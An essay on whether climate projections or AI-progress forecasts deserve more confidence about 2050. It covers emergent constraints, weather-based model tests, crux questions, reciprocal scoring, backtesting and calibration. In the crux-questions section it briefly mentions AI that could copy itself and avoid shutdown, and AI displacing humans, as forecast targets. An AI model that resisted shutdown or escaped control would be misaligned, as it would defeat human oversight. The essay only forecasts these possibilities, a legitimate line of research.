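Peter Caldwell and colleagues (2018) examined 19 proposed constraints on climate sensitivity. Only four had a correlation that came from the process the original researchers had suggested. Caldwell's team questioned the credibility of six others and could not test a further six, because no one had given a testable explanation for them. Manuel Schlund and colleagues (2020) applied 11 constraints, most of them developed on the previous generation of models, to the CMIP6 models and found that most had become weaker.

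One relation between models' short-term and long-term behavior that has held up concerns snow. Melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Alex Hall and Xin Qu reported in 2006 that models in which this effect was strong each spring also showed a strong effect under long-term warming. The relation held in the next generation of models too, probably because the same process operates in spring and over decades. But it constrains only the feedback from snow, which is a small part of global warming. And even a relation that holds in every model could fail in reality if all the models leave out something important.

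### Using weather and seasonal forecasts to test climate models

Climate models and weather models calculate clouds and storms in much the same way, so scientists can run a climate model as a weather forecast and check it the next day. Christensen and Berner (2019) note that errors that develop over days or weeks often resemble a model's errors in long climate runs.

*Using NWP to assess climate models* (Rodwell and Palmer, 2007; NWP is numerical weather prediction) used this to investigate alarming results from an earlier project. That project had run thousands of simulations with altered versions of one climate model and found sensitivities of up to about 12 °C. According to ECMWF's *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction*, every version above 6 °C included a fivefold cut in how much the air rising in storm clouds mixes with its surroundings.

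Rodwell and Palmer made the same change in the weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Every six hours, ECMWF combines the model's latest forecast with new observations to produce the best estimate of the current weather. These corrections should average about zero over a month if the model's physics is right, but if the model always cools the air too fast, they will keep warming it. Rodwell and Palmer measured the model's drift in the first few time steps of each forecast for January 2005.

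| Version of the model | Average temperature drift (°C per day) | Overall error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Different treatment of clouds | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Mixing cut to a fifth | 0.61 | 1.27 |
| Mixing tripled | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The version with little mixing did much worse than the others in the short test, which is a good reason to doubt the extreme sensitivities that depended on it. A slower test could have missed the problem. By the fifth day, other parts of the model had partly compensated for it, and the forecast of Amazon rainfall was no worse than the standard version's. One version that failed the short test passed a conventional test of present-day climate.

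The method works only for processes that act quickly enough to affect the weather, which excludes sea ice and the deep ocean. About 80% of the settings altered in one influential study involved these fast processes. A model can also pass the test and still be wrong about the long run.

The UK's Met Office later tried the test on a climate model whose sensitivity had jumped from 3.2 to 5.5 °C between versions. Two changes to how the model handled clouds and aerosols had caused much of the increase. Reversing either change made the six-hour forecasts slightly worse, and reversing both made them worse still, raising the error score from 0.97 to 1.03. The changes had apparently made the model's clouds more realistic.

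A six-hour forecast can't show that a sensitivity of 5.5 °C is right. Sherwood and colleagues found that past climates provide the strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, and a six-hour forecast can't test a model against them. An old error may also have been offsetting another, in which case fixing only the first would have made the model's overall sensitivity less accurate. Palmer (2020), in *Short-term tests for long-term estimates*, still sees great potential in such tests if forecasters unify their weather and climate models.

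Palmer and three colleagues had proposed a more ambitious use of short forecasts in 2008. They wanted to correct the probabilities in climate projections using the calibration of seasonal forecasts. Suppose a wet winter normally happens one year in three, and climate models give an 80% chance of one late in the century. If seasonal forecasts have in the past moved twice as far from one-third as they should have, the corrected probability is

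$$0.33 + 0.5 \times (0.80 - 0.33) \approx 0.57$$

If seasonal forecasts contained no information at all, the correction would return the probability to one-third.

The argument for this is that the same processes connect ocean temperatures to regional rainfall over a season and over a century, so a model that gets them wrong in seasonal forecasts is unlikely to get them right in long-run projections. But seasonal forecasts depend heavily on the state of the ocean at the start, while long-run projections depend on greenhouse gases. Seasonal forecasts for a region can be poor because El Niño has little effect there, even if the region will clearly get wetter as the world warms. Returning the probability to one-third would then throw away good information. Good seasonal forecasts can also lead to too much confidence in a long-run projection, because they don't test how vegetation or the deep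 ocean will respond over decades.

### Crux questions about AI risk

Forecasts based on judgement have no equations to run on past data, so researchers can instead ask people who disagree about the long run to find cruxes, which are events in the next few years that would change their minds.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. By the end of the eight-week project, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

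The researchers asked how much a person would expect each possible crux to change their forecast. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her expected forecast is still 25%, because if she expected it to fall on average, she should already have lowered it. A crux is useful when the two possible forecasts are far apart and neither outcome is too unlikely.

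One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

Near-term questions did so little to resolve the disagreement partly because the two groups disagreed mostly about later events. Each group's median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of harmful behaviour, while the worried group cared more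 about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

These figures depend on people correctly predicting how they will react, and in 2030 they may find reasons not to change their minds. The researchers also didn't measure how the cruxes were related, so no one can assume that 20 of them would settle the argument. Even if the groups agreed, they could both be wrong.

### Reciprocal scoring

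People usually try harder when someone scores their forecasts, but nobody can pay them for an accurate forecast about 2100 until the outcome is known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, proposes instead putting skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If the groups can't communicate and each expects the other to forecast as accurately as it can, the best strategy is to do the same.

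In an experiment with questions that had known answers, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method for its long-run questions.

The score rewards agreement, so forecasters who share a mistake can score as well as those who are right. In 2021 a forecaster might have correctly expected AI to reach 50% on the MATH benchmark within a year. If she thought others would say about 13%, as Hypermind's forecasters did, she would have scored best by saying 13% too. Benchmark results eventually expose such an error, but an error in a forecast about 2100 could go undetected for most of a century. Success on questions with known answers therefore gives only limited support for using the method where people have little evidence and similar assumptions.

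### Backtesting AI trends

Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends can backtest their methods by making forecasts from past dates, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. This tests whether the methods would have worked, as long as the forecasters don't use anything learned later.

That condition is hard to meet. METR wrote most of its tasks years after the release of the earliest AI models in its record, and no one in 2019 was measuring AI by how long tasks take people. An analyst who backtests the trend in task time horizons today has already benefited from hindsight by choosing a measure that turned out to grow fairly smoothly.

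METR's record is also only seven years long. If an analyst uses three of those years to fit the first trend, the remaining four allow only two separate two-year tests and no five-year test.

A backtest can at least show that a curve doesn't fit the past. In 2025 a blogger called titotal extended one of the curves behind *AI 2027* backwards and found that it matched METR's older measurements poorly. The curve assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. Titotal's criticism of the claim that past data supported the curve was fair, but the backtest couldn't show that growth would stay steady. METR's later measurements suggest that growth did speed up.

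A method can also pass a backtest and then forecast badly. In April 2024, a backtest would have favoured extending the Epoch Capabilities Index in a straight line, just before its growth rate nearly doubled.

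## Which record justifies more confidence about the long run

No one can yet directly measure the accuracy of a forecast for 2050, so deciding how far to trust one means reasoning from the evidence the two fields already have. One argument for trusting climate projections more is that scientists have checked some of them after decades. An argument for trusting AI forecasting more is that its forecasters find out about their mistakes within a year or so. A third argument is that neither record is enough, and that confidence about the long run has to rest on knowing what causes the outcome.

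### The argument for the slow record

The obvious test of whether a method works 25 years ahead is how its past forecasts turned out at that range. Old climate projections have known results at roughly 10 to 40 years, a range that includes the 24 years to 2050. Most scored AI forecasts have lead times of a few years or less.

People also use climate projections for 2100, which is 74 years away and will probably be much warmer than any year in the record, so the record is only indirect evidence of how accurate those projections are. But 74 years is only about twice the length of the 40-year climate record, while an AI forecaster with a two-year record who forecasts 24 years ahead is covering a period twelve times as long as her record.

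The argument also depends on the projections having been accurate. Most of them got the rate of warming about right, which shows skill but not calibration, because the old projections came without probabilities. Someone building a harbour needs calibration too, to know how wide a range to put around a projection.

A defender could reply that the range can be estimated from past errors. The 17 projections had an average skill of 0.69, so their errors averaged about 31% of the observed warming. If a model projects another 0.6 °C of warming by 2050, that suggests a typical error of about 0.2 °C.

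The harbour builder also has to worry about unusually large errors, and the record is much less useful for judging those. If a new projection is of the same kind as *n* independent earlier ones, the chance that its error will be the largest is 1/(*n* + 1). With 17 earlier projections, that is one in 18. But the 17 have errors in common that a projection for a new period may not share. If they count as only two to six independent tests, the chance is very roughly between one in seven and one in three.

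One of the 17 projections, Rasool and Schneider's, missed by about 80% of the observed warming. A range based only on the record would have to allow for a miss of that size, so the builder would learn little more from it than that the world will get warmer. Leaving out that projection because its physics was wrong is sensible and would give a much more useful range, but that decision relies on physics rather than on the record.

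Finally, nobody uses the climate models of the 1970s and 1980s any more, and their success may be weak evidence for today's models unless the two are alike in the ways that matter for long-run projections. Defenders of the record can answer that global warming depends mainly on how much the surface warms for a given forcing, and that scientists' central estimate of this has barely changed. In 1979 an American panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause about 3 °C of warming, and the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was also 3 °C.

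This is a good answer for global temperature, but it doesn't help with local rainfall, which the simplest early models didn't simulate. Newer models aren't automatically better, because the full set of CMIP6 models has warmed about 25% too fast since 1970.

### The argument for fast feedback

Weather forecasters provide the best evidence that fast feedback can produce calibrated forecasts. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) describes American programmes in which forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures.

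Most people are much worse than weather forecasters at judging how confident to be. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the research up to 1980 and found overconfidence in most tasks, especially hard ones, with weather forecasters the main exception. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside.

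Feedback doesn't guarantee calibration, though. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%. But when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The channel made that forecast almost 5,000 times, too often for chance to explain the gap. Bickel and Kim suspect the cause was software that automatically changed the probability when forecasters edited the wording of a forecast.

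The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when experience produces skill. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. But they mostly agreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded that skilled judgement requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players have both, while stock pickers lack reliable cues, however long they practise.

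| Task | Is the environment regular? | How good is the feedback? | How much practice do people get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's rain | Yes | Clear, within a day | Hundreds of forecasts a year |
| Next year's AI results | While the current trends last | Usually clear, within about a year | A handful of rounds since 2021 |
| Global temperature in 2050 | Yes, for given emissions | Clear, but after decades | One or two rounds in a career |

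By this standard, AI forecasters are better placed than climate modellers but much worse than weather forecasters, who get as many rounds of feedback in a week as AI forecasters have had in five years. Having so few rounds may partly explain why the State of AI Report's success rate hasn't visibly improved.

Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. People who forecast AI progress face a milder version of this problem if companies train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. They can become very good at predicting the scores without learning much about how useful the models are.

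Fast feedback exposes some errors early. The people who forecast MATH scores in August 2021 learned within a year that their timing was off by about three years.

The AI Futures Project used its grading of *AI 2027* to revise its longer forecasts in the same way. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

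A small change in the grade can shift distant dates by years. A milestone ten years away at the predicted pace would take about 15 years at 65% of that pace, but only 12 at 84%, the highest of the group's averages. The calculation also assumes that the pace stays the same apart from the adjustments. The group guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with much confidence whether this transition would start in 2027.

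The weakest point in the argument is the step from next year to 2050, because practice on one-year questions trains judgement about next year. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting rain and temperature than hail. Superforecasters earned their reputation in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, on even shorter-term questions than AI forecasters usually answer. According to Open Philanthropy, most of the tournament's questions had lead times of one to six months.

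Kahneman thought that being skilled at short-term judgements but not long-term ones makes people overconfident. Financial analysts and intelligence officers get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". If he is right, a good one-year record could make an AI forecaster too confident in her forecasts for 2050.

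Calibration might still carry over to longer lead times better than knowledge does. Bickel and Kim note that a forecaster can know less about more distant days and still be calibrated by moving her probabilities towards the base rate. The Weather Channel's forecasts for seven or more days ahead were badly calibrated, but they came almost entirely from computers, so they don't show that a calibrated person becomes less calibrated as lead times grow.

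Experiments with training give only modest support for this hope. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people intensive practice at stating probabilities, with feedback on the results. People improved, and some of the improvement carried over to several related tasks but not to two others. The experiments did not test forecasts decades ahead.

### Revising a forecast instead of trusting it

Supporters of fast feedback also reply that people who can revise their plans don't need much confidence about the long run. A town that expects the sea to rise can build a wall high enough for the next 30 years, on foundations strong enough to carry a taller one. It then needs a good forecast for those 30 years and a rough idea of the worst case after that.

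Revising a decision as new information arrives is often the best way to plan, and it makes a forecaster's regular updates more valuable than any single forecast for 2050. But it works only if the information arrives while people can still change the decision.

Sea level shows how waiting for results can fail. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* (2026) reports an estimate that emissions up to 2050 under current policies could commit the world to an extra 300 mm of sea-level rise by 2300. If the same policies continue to 2090, the estimate rises to 800 mm, of which stringent emissions cuts could avoid about 600 mm. A government that waits until 2050 to see the results can still prevent some of the later rise, but not the first 300 mm.

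The same problem affects forecasts of catastrophe. If the superforecasters' 1% estimate for human extinction by 2100 is much too low, nobody will be able to revise it after an extinction.

### The argument from causes

Both records come from conditions that may not last. On the third view, we have good reason to expect a pattern to continue for 25 years only if we understand what produces it. Track records can help check that understanding but can't replace it.

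Evidence about carbon dioxide comes from laboratory measurements, satellites and ancient climates as well as the temperature record, and a mistake is unlikely to affect all of them in the same way. This is the best reply to the empiricist objection that people learn about causes from past observations too, so appealing to causes still means relying on the past.

Physicists can measure in a laboratory which wavelengths of infrared radiation carbon dioxide absorbs, and they use these measurements to calculate the forcing from doubling its concentration. The eventual warming is that forcing, 3.7 watts per square metre, divided by *λ*, the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming. If only the temperature changed, *λ* would be about 3.2 and the warming about 1.2 °C. Extra water vapour and melting ice reduce *λ*, and clouds probably do too, which brings it to around 1.2 and the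 warming to about 3 °C. High warming is hard to rule out because the same error in *λ* changes the result more when *λ* is small. Lowering *λ* from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the warming from 2.5 to 3.1 °C, but lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the warming from 4.1 to 6.2 °C.

A more serious objection is that people who think they understand the causes can easily be wrong, as Broecker was about his natural cycles. But scientists also used theory to catch mistakes that the temperature record was too short to show. Schneider found the error in his 1971 projection this way, and four more years of temperature data could not have helped him.

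Kahneman and Klein partly support this view. They advise people to judge a forecast by how predictable its subject is, as well as by how much opportunity the forecaster has had to learn about it. Their claim that long-term political forecasting is essentially impossible now looks too strong, given how well the specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast 25 years ahead, although the causes of proliferation are fairly well understood.

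Knowing the causes helps less with AI, although researchers know something about them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But no one has a comparable way to get from a model's loss to the work it can do, or from there to its effects on the economy. The AI Futures Project's model links computing power to automated coding partly through task time horizons, so the link depends on the same few years of data as the trend itself.

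Climate science also has a gap, because emissions can't be predicted from physics. This matters less before 2050 than after. The IPCC's 2021 best estimates of warming for 2041–2060, relative to the late nineteenth century, range from 1.6 °C with very low emissions to 2.4 °C with very high ones. The world had already warmed by about 1.1 °C by the 2010s. After 2050 the scenarios move much further apart, so forecasting temperature depends increasingly on forecasting politics and technology.

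Of the three positions, the argument from causes seems the strongest to me only in fields that have well-tested causes to appeal to.

 It gives much better support to a projection of global temperature than to a date for advanced AI.

### Whether feedback has narrowed the range for climate sensitivity

If experience were steadily reducing uncertainty about the long run, experts' stated ranges should be getting narrower. Climate sensitivity has the longest history of such ranges. A 1979 panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney based its range on two early models, as *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) notes.

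| Assessment | Range (°C) | Width (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3.0 |
| IPCC, 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3.0 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9 | 1.3 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 1.5 |

The estimated range for climate sensitivity stayed almost the same for 34 years and then halved. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the IPCC's recent ones have at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, while the early ones had no clearly stated probability. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) argues that the likely range has not narrowed significantly since the 1970s. That seems too pessimistic given the table, but the IPCC's wider 90% range in 2021 was still 2 to 5 °C.

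Decades of observed warming are hard to reconcile with a very low climate sensitivity but do little to exclude a high one. Feedback also moved the bottom of the estimated range back and forth. The IPCC lowered it from 2 to 1.5 °C in 2013, partly because of studies that included the slow warming of the 2000s, and raised it to 2.5 °C in 2021.

The narrower range has critics on both sides. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, who has long argued for low sensitivity, reanalyzed the evidence Sherwood and colleagues had used and got a likely range of about 1.75 to 2.7 °C. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), a post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, continues the dispute.

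Recent observations have strengthened the case for faster warming. The Earth now absorbs considerably more energy than it gives off, and *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization* (Douville, 2026) reports that this imbalance has more than doubled in recent decades, much faster than models simulated. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that future warming will probably be greater than standard estimates suggest. Other researchers, using data that include the record years of 2023 and 2024, still put the transient climate response at about 1.8 °C, the IPCC's best estimate. The range of estimates may therefore widen again, as it did in 2013.

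### Whether feedback has narrowed forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecasters | What they are forecasting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | The Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
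| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, including some robotics | October 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives by 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it arrives by 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
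| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2116 |

The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. Combining this with the median date of 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median date would be later than 2050.

AI Impacts, a research group, asked the questions in the last two rows in the same survey. The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks. But the median forecasts are 69 years apart, so the wording of the question changed the forecast more than any benchmark result has.

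Feedback has changed AI forecasts. AI Impacts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. Forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI in around 50 years in 2020 and now expect it in about six. Kokotajlo's median has moved both earlier and later, while his colleague Eli Lifland, looking at the same evidence, still expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s.

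Big revisions can be a sign of learning. For a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent,

$$\text{uncertainty now} = \text{expected uncertainty later} + \text{expected squared revision}$$

where uncertainty means the variance of the date. Suppose her standard deviation is 25 years, so her variance is 625. If she expects to revise her date by about 13 years over the next year, that accounts for 169, and on average her standard deviation should fall to about 21 years. Revisions of this size year after year, with no narrowing, would suggest that her earlier ranges were too narrow.

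It is hard to tell whether AI forecasters have passed this test, because the published figures are mostly medians and the questions keep changing. Five years of fast feedback have moved many predicted dates earlier, but the forecasters haven't converged. Metaculus forecasters and the LEAP experts can look up the same benchmark scores, yet their medians for fairly similar milestones are almost 20 years apart.

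### A reader in 1988 deciding how far to trust Hansen

When Hansen testified to the Senate, the record of climate projections gave little basis for judging how much warming to expect over the next 30 years. The oldest modern projections were 18 years old, long enough to see that the world was warming but not to judge the rate well. By the earlier estimate of noise, it would have taken until about 2007 to tell warming of 0.3 °C per decade from 0.2 °C, and by then the slow warming after 1998 was making the long-run rate harder to judge.

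Fast feedback would not have helped much either. Hansen had no record of scored yearly forecasts. He forecast the cooling after Pinatubo four years after his long-range projections, and the success of that forecast couldn't show whether his model was too sensitive.

She could have learned more by comparing his model with other evidence about the causes. Its sensitivity was 4.2 °C, near the top of the Charney panel's range. Scenario B projected about 0.29 °C of warming per decade. Scaling that in proportion to a sensitivity of 3 °C gives

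$$0.29 \times \frac{3}{4.2} \approx 0.21$$

and the ends of the panel's range give about 0.10 and 0.31. The observed rate since 1984 has been 0.23 °C per decade.

This answer is much better than either record could have given her, but it is less impressive than it looks. Warming over a few decades rises less than proportionally with sensitivity, so the scaling overcorrects, and that error happens to offset Scenario B's excess forcing. The check also wasn't independent, because one of the two models behind the Charney range was an earlier model from Hansen's own group. She would have been right to expect substantial warming and to think that Scenario B was probably somewhat high, but not to trust the estimate to two decimal places. The later record was still necessary because nobody in 1988 could rule out that all the models had missed something important.

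### A calibrated AI forecaster who is asked about 2050

Suppose an AI forecaster has answered 1,000 one-year questions with perfect calibration, and someone asks her what AI will be able to do in 2050. Her record is better than any real one, but it contains less evidence than it seems to. If she answered 200 questions a year for five years, and the errors within each year had a correlation of 0.3, her 1,000 forecasts would provide about as much evidence as 16 independent ones, so her perfect calibration would be partly luck.

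Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows much about AI. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always says 50% is as well calibrated as one who is right every time. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can become almost perfectly calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about what causes them. Before trusting an AI forecaster's record, one should also check her discrimination, meaning how well her probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't, and whether she predicts better than a simple trend.

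Even if she passes those checks too, she won't have the feedback about 2050 that she had about next year. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that such feedback matters even for a perfectly rational forecaster. If she learns each outcome before making her next forecast, she should expect to be well calibrated. If she has to make all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes, she should expect to be well calibrated only if she thinks the events are independent.

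For example, she might give a 70% chance to each of 100 statements about 2050, most of which depend on whether AI systems take over AI research. She thinks there is a 5 in 7 chance that they will, in which case about 90 of the statements will come true. Otherwise only about 20 will. Each 70% is an honest and consistent forecast, since

$$\frac{5}{7} \times 0.9 + \frac{2}{7} \times 0.2 = 0.7$$

but she doesn't expect 70 of the statements to come true. She expects about 90 or about 20, and in either case she will look badly calibrated.

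Her record still suggests that she is careful with probabilities and doesn't usually claim to know more than she does, so if she gives a very wide range for 2050, that is a reason to doubt people who give narrow ones. If she gives a narrow range herself, her record is a poor reason to believe it, and she should explain which causes she expects to keep operating for 24 years and why. Anyone who can wait should also ask her again every year, because by 2049 the question will call for a short-range forecast, which she is good at.
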